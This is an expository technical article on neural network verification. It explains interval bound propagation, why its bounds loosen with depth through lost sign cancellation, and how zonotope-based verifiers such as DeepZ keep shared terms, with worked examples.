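# Interval Bound Propagation and Dependency-Preserving Reachability in Neural Network Verification

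## Reachable sets and interval bound propagation

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a desired property on every input in some region. The property might be that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly, or that a collision-avoidance system for drones never reports "clear" while another aircraft is close and on a collision course. A verifier usually computes a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce on the region, then checks whether everything in that set satisfies the property. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of these methods. It carries only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. Because it doesn't track how neurons vary together, its sets can become far too large in deep networks. Dependency-preserving methods track some of these relationships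 but need more computation.

Testing is a poor substitute for such a proof, even when the tests actively search for errors. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies a handwritten digit as an eight. A standard gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, failed to change that classification when every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network classifies as a two.

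### What a verifier has to show

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies the previous layer's output z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The map from z to Wz + b is affine. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), where a is the neuron's entry of Wz + b. A neuron is active on an input if a is positive and inactive if a is negative. The last layer usually has no activation function.

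The most common input region is a box of radius ε around a given input x0, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. A classifier assigns each class i a score y_i and predicts the class with the highest score. If t is the correct class, the network is robust on the box when y_i − y_t < 0 for every other class i and every input in the box. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that the classifier is robust on the box if and only if the largest value of each of these score differences over the box is negative.

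*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2020) puts this and many other properties into one form. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to show that f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X. The reachable set is the exact set of outputs f(x) for x in X, and the property holds when this set lies inside Y. An enclosure is a computed set that contains the reachable set and possibly other points.

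A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, in addition, it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only where one exists. An enclosure contains the whole reachable set, so if the enclosure lies inside Y, the property holds, and a verifier that relies on this test is sound. If part of the enclosure lies outside Y, either the network can produce an output in that part, which makes the property false, or it can't. The enclosure alone does not distinguish these cases, so the verifier has to answer "unknown" or go on working. A loose enclosure can therefore keep the verifier from proving a true property, but it does not affect soundness. To establish a violation, the verifier needs an actual input whose output falls outside Y.

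### Why exact verification is hard

Fixing each neuron in a ReLU network as active or inactive reduces the network to a single affine map. Finding its largest output on the part of the box where the neurons have those states is then a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But there can be too many combinations of states to check. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole box has only one possible state. An unstable neuron, one whose input bounds include both negative and positive values, could be active or inactive, so n unstable neurons allow up to 2^n combinations.

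In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that this explosion also happens in practice when a general-purpose solver enumerates the cases. Before their work, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their solver splits on a neuron only when necessary, and they used it to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. These networks were much larger than those verified before, but still far smaller than an image classifier.

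A better solver is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, including thousands that appear intractable. Katz and colleagues stated this hardness result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that one component of the original construction, meant to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1, also admits every value in between.

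Their corrected argument turns a 3-SAT problem into a network. The goal in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". One of their constructions needs only a single hidden layer and works as follows for n variables and m clauses.

- Each variable becomes an input x in [0,1], with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two neurons compute ReLU(1/2 − x) and ReLU(x − 1/2). Their sum is the distance of x from 1/2, so it equals 1/2 at x = 0 and x = 1 and is smaller everywhere between.
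- Each clause becomes one neuron, ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three terms: x for a plain variable, 1 − x for a negated one. On inputs of 0 and 1 this neuron gives 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it is not.
- The output adds the variable neurons and subtracts the clause neurons.

The output can never exceed n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause neuron gives 0, which means that the inputs satisfy the 3-SAT formula. A verifier that always decides correctly whether the output stays below n/2 on the unit box can therefore solve 3-SAT. Strictly, the NP-hard question here is whether a bad output exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a special case of it is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for complementary problems.

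*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bounding method, including IBP, must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks. The result does not establish how loose IBP's bounds are on the networks people actually use.

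They also analyzed a brute-force method that lists every region on which the network is affine. For n hidden neurons, ℓ layers and d inputs, this takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial in the size of the network. They showed that one cannot do essentially better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time, which grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, where n is now the number of variables. The argument that brute force is optimal therefore no longer holds, but the NP-hardness results are unaffected because they never used the hypothesis. The algorithm itself does not provide a faster verifier. In *OpenAI's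 claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits into a computer.

### How interval bound propagation works

IBP is approximate by design. It encloses the possible values of each layer in a box, with one interval per neuron, and computes each box from the previous layer's box.

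A convenient way to store a box is by its centre μ and its radius δ, two vectors with one entry per neuron, so that neuron j ranges from μ_j − δ_j to μ_j + δ_j. For the input box, μ is x0 and every entry of δ is ε. An affine layer with weights W and bias b turns this into

μ′ = Wμ + b,  δ′ = |W|δ,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The rule for the centre is just the layer itself. For the radius, consider a neuron that computes 3z1 − 2z2, where z1 can move by 0.1 either way and z2 by 0.5. The result moves furthest up when z1 is at its top and z2 at its bottom, by 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3, and furthest down in the opposite case. The signs of the weights determine which end of each interval matters, and only their sizes enter the radius.

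For the ReLU that follows, IBP switches to the endpoints l = μ − δ and u = μ + δ and applies the function to both, giving max(0, l) and max(0, u). This is correct because ReLU never decreases, so the smallest and largest inputs give the smallest and largest outputs. The same rule works for other non-decreasing activations, such as tanh and the sigmoid. An interval above zero passes through unchanged, one below zero shrinks to the single value 0, and the interval [l, u] of an unstable neuron becomes [0, u]. IBP then converts back to centre and radius and moves on to the next layer.

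*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, writes the affine step directly in terms of endpoints instead of centre and radius. The lower bound pairs positive weights with lower endpoints and negative weights with upper ones, and the upper bound does the reverse. The result is the same, but Gowal and colleagues point out that this form takes four matrix multiplications, while the centre and radius form takes two. An ordinary forward pass takes one per layer, so IBP is usually said to take about as much computation as two forward passes, regardless of the size of the box or the number of unstable neurons. By comparison, when Gowal and colleagues checked their trained networks with a complete solver, they allowed it ten minutes per test image before switching to a relaxation that took less computation.

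They also found that the verifier can get tighter bounds at the last layer by subtracting the two classes' rows of weights before applying the interval rule. Suppose a hidden neuron z ranges over [0,1] and the two scores are y1 = z + 1 and y2 = z, so class 1 wins by exactly 1 on every input. Bounding the scores separately puts y1 in [1,2] and y2 in [0,1], so the upper bound on y2 − y1 is 1 − 1 = 0, and the proof of robustness fails. If the verifier subtracts the rows first, z cancels and the difference is −1. This adds almost no computation, because the last layer and the subtraction are both affine and merge into one affine map.

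Interval arithmetic predates neural networks. Rosalind Cicely Young published rules for calculating with ranges of numbers in 1931, and the modern subject dates from Ramon E. Moore's *Interval Analysis* (1966). Moore wanted computers to produce guaranteed error bounds along with their results, including bounds on their own rounding errors. For the same reason, a strictly sound verification program has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Sebastian Thrun propagated intervals through neural networks in the mid-1990s, and in 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella verified small networks with an interval abstraction. Around 2017 Katz and colleagues, and separately Rüdiger Ehlers, used interval bounds inside exact solvers. In 2018 Mirman and colleagues and Dvijotham and colleagues used them in training, and Gowal and colleagues showed that large networks can learn weights for which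 these simple bounds are fairly tight.

### The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

If x ranges over [−1,1], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2,2]. Its upper bound is the largest value of the first x minus the smallest value of the second. This excess width is called the dependency problem, and it arises because the rules treat two occurrences of the same variable as if they varied independently. The problem can be less obvious, as with x² + x, whose exact range on [−1,1] is [−1/4, 2], whereas adding the ranges of x² and x gives [−1, 2].

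Rewriting a short formula often fixes this problem. The second example becomes (x + 1/2)² − 1/4, which contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. This seldom works for a neural network. Every neuron in a fully connected layer feeds every neuron in the next, so after two layers each input reaches a neuron's output along many paths. Merging two consecutive affine layers into one still lets terms with opposite signs cancel, but a ReLU between them prevents the merger wherever its neuron is unstable.

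The wrapping effect is the loss of precision that comes from enclosing each intermediate set in an upright box. Rotating the square [−1,1] × [−1,1] by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from −√2 to √2 in both directions, with twice the area. Another 45-degree rotation makes the true square upright again, at its original size. A method that keeps only boxes has to rotate the larger box instead, and the new box around the result reaches from −2 to 2. After eight rotations the square is back where it began, while the box reaches from −16 to 16. A rotation is an affine layer, so IBP computes exactly these boxes for a network of eight such layers.

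Both effects occur because a box contains every combination of values from its intervals. Enclosing a set in a box therefore treats its coordinates as if they varied independently, but in the rotated square, when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be 0.

### Exact for each layer, loose for the whole

Given a box as input, IBP returns the smallest possible output box for any single affine or ReLU layer. An affine layer attains each IBP bound at some corner of the input box, and a ReLU attains its bounds at the two endpoints of its input interval, so any smaller interval would leave out a value that the layer can produce. The output box is also the smallest possible for an affine layer followed by a ReLU, because each neuron then applies an increasing function to one exactly bounded number. All of the error in IBP's bounds comes from composition. The box around one layer's values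 includes combinations that no input produces, and the next layer's bounds have to cover those too.

Mao and colleagues define IBP this way, as the best box for each layer applied in sequence, and compare it with the best box for the whole network, which is the smallest box around the true outputs. For two layers with weights V and then W, no activations, and an input box of radius δ, the smallest box has radius |WV|δ and the IBP box has radius |W||V|δ. The IBP box can be larger because it uses the absolute values of each layer's weights, so positive and negative products cannot cancel. They also give an example of a small ReLU network with inputs in [−1,1] × [−1,1]. The wrong class's score always stays at least 0.3 below the right one's, so the network is robust. IBP can only show that the wrong score exceeds the right one by no more than 0.6, so the verifier returns "unknown". The smallest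 box around the true outputs would prove robustness.

Some researchers avoid wrapping by using intervals within a single layer. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025), a method for training one network on a series of tasks, uses intervals to bound how far an update can change the output of an affine layer, where the bounds are exact. It does not carry intervals through the large image network underneath, because wrapping would make the bounds too conservative. Verification cannot be limited to one layer, because the box is given at the first layer and the property concerns the last.

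The smallest networks already show the effect. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1,1], and let

r1 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  r2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  y = r1 + r2.

The exact range of y follows from four cases. If both neurons are active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only r1 is active, y = x1 + x2, and if only r2 is active, y = x1 − x2, both of which are also at most 2. If neither is active, y = 0. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, y equals 2, and at x1 = x2 = 0, it equals 0. Since y is continuous, it takes every value in between, so its exact range is [0,2].

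IBP starts with centre (0,0) and radius (1,1). The first-layer weights are all 1 or −1, so both sums have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU to the endpoints −2 and 2 gives [0,2] for both neurons, or centre 1 and radius 1. Adding the two intervals gives centre 2 and radius 2, or [0,4].

| Quantity | Exact range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2,2] | [−2,2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−2,2] | [−2,2] |
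| r1 | [0,2] | [0,2] |
| r2 | [0,2] | [0,2] |
| y = r1 + r2 | [0,2] | [0,4] |

Every row except the last is exact. The upper bound of 4 requires r1 and r2 to both equal 2, which no input produces. For r1 to equal 2, both inputs must be 1, but then x1 − x2 = 0 and r2 = 0. For r2 to equal 2, the inputs must be 1 and −1, which makes r1 = 0. The pairs that do occur fill the triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), where r1 + r2 never exceeds 2. IBP replaces this triangle with the smallest box that contains it, a square with twice the area, and y exceeds 2 only in the added half. With these bounds, a verifier can prove that y stays below 5, but it must return "unknown" both for the true claim that y stays below 3 and for the false claim that y stays below 1.

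The effect of the square's extra half on the output bounds depends on what the last layer computes. If it computed r1 − r2 instead, IBP would return [−2,2], which is exact because the extremes occur at (2,0) and (0,2), and both points lie in the triangle. The square is the same in both cases, but the bound on the sum is loose because the sum is largest at the corner that no input reaches.

IBP makes the same error once for each of the n variables in the 3-SAT network of Sälzer and Lange. It allows ReLU(1/2 − x) and ReLU(x − 1/2) to reach 1/2 together, although one needs x = 0 and the other x = 1. Its upper bound on the output is therefore n for every formula, satisfiable or not, while the true maximum is never more than n/2. For satisfiable formulas the bound is only about twice the true maximum, because the network has just one hidden layer in which to lose information. In a deeper network,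 the enlarged box becomes the input to the next layer, which enlarges it again. In the randomly initialised linear networks that Mao and colleagues analysed, the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width falls exponentially with depth.

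## How interval error grows with network depth

In the rotation example from the previous section, the IBP box is 16 times too wide because each of the eight 45-degree layers multiplies its radius by √2.

The IBP radius after a full turn depends on how many layers the turn is split into. A rotation by an angle θ multiplies the radius by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that this factor is at most √2. At 90 degrees it is exactly 1, because the layer only swaps the coordinates and flips a sign. At small angles it is barely more than 1, but a full turn then takes many layers.

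| Angle per layer | Layers in a full turn | Exact radius | IBP radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 10° | 36 | 1 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 1 | 480 |

As the angle shrinks further, the IBP radius approaches e^(2π), about 535. All of these networks return their input unchanged, so the error comes from how the computation is split into layers. It does not depend on depth alone, since going from 36 layers to 360 makes the final box only 2.4 times larger.

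The IBP box can grow while the true set shrinks. Xie and Alanwar give the example of the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), which rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shortens every vector by 15%, but multiplies the IBP radius by 1.2. After 20 such layers, every vector has less than 4% of its original length, but the IBP box is 38 times as wide as the input box. Their networks apply the matrix once per time step, and the arithmetic is the same for a stack of layers.

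### Where the cancellation goes

The radius formulas given earlier for two linear layers extend to any number. Mao and colleagues prove this for deep linear networks, which are stacks of affine layers with no activation functions between them. Biases only move the centre of a box, so the radii depend on the weight matrices W_1, …, W_L alone. For an input box of radius ε in every coordinate,

exact radius = |W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1| ε,  IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W_2| |W_1| ε,

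where ε now stands for a vector with that number in every entry. For the eight rotations, the product inside the first formula is the identity matrix, which gives a radius of 1. In the second formula, every entry of every factor is 1/√2. Multiplying the eight factors gives a matrix with 8 in all four places, and each row adds up to 16.

Each entry of W_L ⋯ W_1 is a sum over all the paths from one input to one output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Products with opposite signs cancel in the exact formula but not in the IBP formula. An eight-layer network with 500 neurons in each of its seven hidden layers has 500^7, or about 8 × 10^18, paths from each input to each output.

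Propagation tightness, written τ, is the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. Each output has its own τ. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are very loose. The eight rotations have τ = 1/16. In the running example from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the IBP range is twice as wide as the exact one, so τ = 1/2. Removing the two ReLUs leaves y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, with an exact range of [−2,2] and an IBP range of [−4,4]. Here τ is again 1/2, because IBP counts both paths from x2 even though they cancel.

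### When IBP is exact

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP returns the exact box for every input box. Two linear layers have this property if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs. This is because the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values exactly when no two terms have opposite signs.

Suppose the first layer has rows (1, 2) and (−1, −1), and the second has rows (1, −3) and (−2, 1). Their product has rows (4, 5) and (−3, −5). IBP multiplies the absolute values, which gives rows (4, 5) and (3, 5), so for ε = 1 the exact and IBP radii are both 9 and 8. Half of the weights are negative, but the terms summed in each entry of the product have the same sign, so nothing cancels. If the last weight of the first layer changes from −1 to 1, the product has rows (4, −1) and (−3, −3), with exact radii of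 5 and 6. IBP ignores the sign, so it still returns 9 and 8, and τ drops to 0.56 for the first output and 0.75 for the second.

The condition restricts what the two layers can compute together. If no weight is zero, every two-by-two block of the product must contain an even number of negative entries, so the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. In a ten-by-ten product, that leaves 19 of the 100 signs free. Mao and colleagues give the example of a product with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4), which fails because it has one negative entry. This restriction need not hold when some weights are zero. If the first layer is the identity and the second is that same matrix, only one path with a non-zero product joins each input to each output, so IBP is exact.

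The condition becomes stricter with more layers because more paths have to agree. Networks with only non-negative weights always satisfy it, but they can represent fewer functions and perform worse. Diagonal weight matrices also satisfy it because they never mix neurons.

### Random weights

Before training, the signs of the weights are random, so paths agree in sign only by chance. Mao and colleagues calculated τ for two linear layers with independent, zero-mean Gaussian weights by dividing the expected exact radius by the expected IBP radius.

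With d hidden neurons, d paths connect each input to each output. The weight variances scale both radii equally, so they cancel in the ratio, and each path can be written as a product X_k Y_k of two standard normal variables.

- IBP adds up the absolute values |X_k||Y_k|. The expected absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the expected sum is 2d/π.
- The exact radius uses |X_1 Y_1 + ⋯ + X_d Y_d|. For fixed values of the Y_k, the sum inside is normal with variance Y_1² + ⋯ + Y_d², so its expected absolute value is √(2/π) times the length of the vector (Y_1, …, Y_d).
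- The expected length of that vector is √2 Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

Dividing the exact value by the IBP value gives

τ(d) = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)).

When d terms have random signs, they partly cancel, so their sum is of order √d, while the sum of their absolute values is of order d. With two hidden neurons, τ is π/4, or about 0.79. With 500, it is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide after two layers.

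For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues group the layers in pairs. Each pair costs at least a factor of τ(d), where d is now the smallest hidden width, so a linear network with L layers satisfies

τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. For eight layers of width 500, this gives 0.056^4, or about 10^−5. Both radii of a linear network are proportional to ε. At that value of τ, IBP can prove robustness only for perturbations about 100,000 times smaller than the largest ones the network really withstands.

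Even this bound overstates how tight IBP is, because it ignores the cancellation between one pair and the next. The two-layer calculation extends to all the layers at once. A Gaussian matrix multiplies the length of any vector by a random factor whose distribution does not depend on the vector, so every hidden layer contributes the same ratio. If all L − 1 hidden layers have width d, τ is exactly τ(d)^(L−1). For the eight-layer network, that is 0.056^7, or about 2 × 10^−9.

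The error grows at the same rate per layer with random orthogonal layers as with wide Gaussian ones. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analysed orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect n-dimensional space and preserve all lengths. Each such layer multiplies the IBP radius by about √(2n/π), which is 17.8 for n = 500. The radius of the smallest box containing the true outputs grows by this factor only once, however many layers there are.

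### Why rescaling the weights does not help

A suitable choice of random weights can stop the IBP box from growing. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated that the box's width in an untrained ReLU network is multiplied, on average, by (n/2)·E|W| from one layer to the next, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average absolute weight. The formula divides by 2 because the ReLU halves the expected width.

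Under Xavier initialisation, a common default that keeps ordinary signals at a stable size, a layer with n inputs widens the box by a factor of √n/4, which is 45 for 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. This helped them train certifiably robust networks in far fewer passes through the data, because the bounds no longer exploded at the start of training.

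The smaller weights shrink the true set too. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant multiplies the exact radius and the IBP radius by the same constant, so τ stays the same. In a ReLU network with 500 inputs to each neuron, the weights of Shi and colleagues shrink a typical small change in the signal to about 8% of its size at every layer. The IBP box keeps its width, so it becomes looser with each layer relative to the set it encloses. The gaps between class scores shrink along with the signal, and the box must fit inside those gaps to prove robustness.

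Mao and colleagues confirmed this on networks with this initialisation. As they added layers, τ fell exponentially. The training loss computed from IBP bounds also fell slightly, which by itself would suggest that the bounds were getting a little better.

### ReLU networks

The product formulas do not apply directly to a ReLU network, because each neuron can switch between active and inactive. But if no neuron's pre-activation is exactly 0 at a given input, no neuron switches very close to that input, so the network is affine there. Mao and colleagues delete the inactive neurons and apply the formulas to the rest. This gives the local τ at that input, which compares how fast the exact box and the IBP box start to grow as ε rises from 0.

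Local τ can vary within a single network. In the running example, both hidden neurons are active at x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, where the output is 2·x1 and local τ is 1/2. At x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5, only r1 is active, so nothing cancels and local τ is 1.

In an untrained two-layer ReLU network, each hidden neuron is active with probability 1/2, so about half of the d paths are inactive. Losing these paths halves the IBP radius but reduces the exact radius only by a factor of about √2, because the exact radius scales with the square root of the number of paths. Local τ is therefore about √2 times its value for the linear network. Mao and colleagues checked this factor by simulation on MNIST and found 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the predicted 1.414.

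This makes little difference to a deep network. If the same factor applied at each of the seven hidden layers of the eight-layer, width-500 network, τ would rise only from about 2 × 10^−9 to 2 × 10^−8.

Mao and colleagues also measured local τ in untrained convolutional networks of various sizes. It fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth in both the ReLU and the linear networks. They plotted the results for 3 to 13 layers on an axis that runs down to 10^−18.

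Local τ is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. To test it at realistic sizes, Mao and colleagues computed the exact output boxes with mixed-integer linear programming, which encodes the state of each unstable neuron as a 0-or-1 variable. They used a three-layer convolutional network small enough for this calculation, and trained one version on IBP bounds and another on images altered by an attack. On MNIST, with training at ε = 0.05, the average error of local τ was below 0.5% for perturbations up to that size and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for the attack-trained version, while local τ was about 1.2% too high for the IBP-trained one.

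Local τ works well here partly because few neurons change state. Only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the perturbation sizes researchers usually study. IBP also misclassifies few stable neurons when there are only three layers. In a deeper network with loose bounds, a neuron's interval can include 0 even though its true input never changes sign. IBP then has to allow for both states, which local τ does not account for. In the running example, τ is 1/2 over the whole input box but 1 over a small enough box around x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5.

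These falsely unstable neurons also affect exact solvers that take their bounds from IBP. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, explains that a mixed-integer program needs a 0-or-1 variable for every neuron that its bounds cannot prove stable. Wider bounds also weaken the linear relaxation that the solver uses to rule out cases. The error that IBP accumulates over many layers can therefore slow an exact solver without changing its answer.

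### Trained networks

The theorems on random weights concern averages, so an individual network may have a higher or lower τ. If the network is linear, the product formulas give τ directly. Training is a bigger difficulty because trained weights are no longer independent, and their signs could agree or cancel more than those of random weights.

If data with many coordinates lie in a k-dimensional subspace, a linear network can compress each point to k numbers and then restore it perfectly. Mao and colleagues analysed the structured weights that do this for a randomly oriented subspace, when k is much smaller than the number of coordinates. The exact radius grows by a factor of about √(2k/π), and the IBP radius by about 2k/π. The ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius is therefore about √(π/(2k)), the same as for two random layers with k hidden neurons, even though the structured weights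 reconstruct the data perfectly.

Krukowski and colleagues write that intervals also grow exponentially with depth in trained networks, but their theorem covers only random orthogonal layers. In their experiments on image networks with ordinary training, IBP soon gave bounds on the class probabilities that ran from 0 to 1, while a method that tracks linear dependencies still gave informative bounds. These experiments do not isolate the effect of depth, because the small, medium and large convolutional networks they tested also differ in other ways.

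Interval error can be large even in a two-layer network after ordinary training. Xie and Alanwar trained small two-layer sequence models to classify film reviews. IBP overstated the effect of a tiny perturbation on the winning class's lead by a factor of between 508 and 178,000, depending on the model. The inverse of this factor is a version of τ for the lead. Each layer in these models contains several operations, including a normalisation, a convolution and a gate, so IBP can lose information at more steps than the layer count suggests.

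*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on depth itself from tests of more than 1,000 trained networks. Pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to the output, tightened the bounds on the neurons' inputs. The improvement compounded from layer to layer, so deep and narrow networks gained the most. A possible explanation, based on the product formulas, is that IBP adds up the absolute values of all the paths, and setting a weight to zero removes every path through it. However, the tests measured the absolute width of the bounds and do not establish that τ improved, because pruning can also change the true set.

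Training that directly penalises wide IBP bounds can raise τ. Mao and colleagues used it to bring τ close to 1, with some loss of accuracy, whereas training on adversarial examples barely changed τ. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, also reports much higher τ in networks trained for larger perturbations.

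## Zonotopes: sets that keep shared terms

Training can tighten IBP's bounds, but a verifier often has to take a network as it is. It can still get tighter bounds by keeping the signs that IBP discards. João Comba and Jorge Stolfi described a way to do this in 1993, for use in computer graphics. Their method, affine arithmetic, writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise factors,

z = c + a_1 ε_1 + a_2 ε_2 + ⋯ + a_q ε_q.

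Each factor ε_i is an unknown number between −1 and 1, so z ranges from c − r to c + r, where r = |a_1| + ⋯ + |a_q|. A factor can appear in the formulas of many neurons, and it has the same value in all of them. If x = ε_1, then x − x = ε_1 − ε_1 = 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−2,2].

The verifier starts with one factor for each input coordinate. An affine layer only multiplies and adds coefficients, so it introduces no error, and terms with the same factor and opposite signs cancel. For instance, the eight 45-degree rotations in the previous section return every coefficient to its starting value, so the radius is 1 instead of 16.

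The formulas for all the neurons in a layer together describe a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor. Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre. In the plane, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel, so it can be a square or a hexagon but not a triangle.

IBP can safely round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but neither direction is always safe for a zonotope's coefficients, because the factor each one multiplies can be positive or negative. DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), therefore stores each coefficient as a small interval.

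### The ReLU step

An unstable ReLU bends the zonotope into a shape that is usually not a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose that shape in a new zonotope. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) cuts the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero, sets the neuron to 0 on the negative part, and encloses both parts in a single zonotope. The cut and the merger both lose precision because their exact results are generally not zonotopes and have to be enclosed in larger ones.

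Even so, they proved more properties with zonotopes than with boxes. They tested whether brightening the lightest pixels could change how a nine-layer network with 200 neurons per layer classified ten handwritten digits from MNIST. Using six limits on the brightening gave 60 properties, of which they proved 11 with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. For a network of the same size trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, they proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. General convex polyhedra can fit such sets more closely, but using them took several days on even the smallest networks.

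DeepZ replaces the cut and the merger with one formula. The idea is to enclose the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines. Suppose the neuron's input z ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, and the lines have slope λ between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(z) − λz is 0 at z = 0 and rises in both directions, reaching λ|l| at z = l and (1 − λ)u at z = u. The larger of these end values is the vertical distance between the lines. Raising λ increases the first and decreases the second, so the distance is smallest where they are equal, which happens at

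λ = u/(u − l).

The difference then ranges from 0 to −ul/(u − l). Half of that maximum is

μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

so for every z in [l, u] the output has the form

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ ε_new

for some ε_new between −1 and 1. The verifier substitutes the affine formula for z and adds ε_new to its list of factors.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents this step as shearing a box into a parallelogram. The parallelogram has area u|l|, twice that of the triangle with corners (l,0), (0,0) and (u,u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Singh and colleagues prove that no other slope gives a smaller parallelogram. They choose the slope for each neuron separately, because minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation. They derive a similar formula for the sigmoid and tanh, where λ is the smaller of the function's slopes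 at l and u.

In the running example, x1 = ε_1 and x2 = ε_2, and both sums range over [−2,2]. This gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, so

r1 = ½(ε_1 + ε_2) + ½ + ½ε_3,
r2 = ½(ε_1 − ε_2) + ½ + ½ε_4,
y = 1 + ε_1 + ½ε_3 + ½ε_4.

The two ε_2 terms cancel, which cannot happen in IBP. The zonotope gives y a range of 1 ± 2, or [−1,3], while IBP gives [0,4] and the exact range is [0,2].

The remaining error arises because the zonotope treats ε_3 and ε_4 as independent of each other and of the inputs. Since ReLU(s) = s/2 + |s|/2, the true value of ½ + ½ε_3 is |x1 + x2|/2, and that of ½ + ½ε_4 is |x1 − x2|/2. For y to equal 3, x1 would have to be 1 and both absolute values would have to be 2, but they always add up to 2 when x1 = 1. This is the dependency problem again, but it now affects only the ReLU errors instead of each neuron's whole value.

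### Why verifiers combine zonotopes with intervals

The zonotope gives a tighter upper bound on y than IBP but a looser lower bound, so neither enclosure contains the other. A verifier can use the zonotope, but not IBP, to prove that y stays below 3.5, and IBP, but not the zonotope, to prove that y stays above −0.5. Both enclosures have a width ratio of 2.

The lower bound is loose because the lower line of the parallelogram passes below zero. At z = l its height is λl, so the zonotope range of r1 is [−1,2] even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. A slope of 0 would give [0,u], exactly as in IBP. If the verifier used slope 0 for every unstable neuron, its bounds would never be looser than IBP's, but the expression for each unstable ReLU's output would no longer include the earlier factors. In the running example, the two ε_2 terms would then disappear before they could cancel,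 and the range of y would be [0,4] again.

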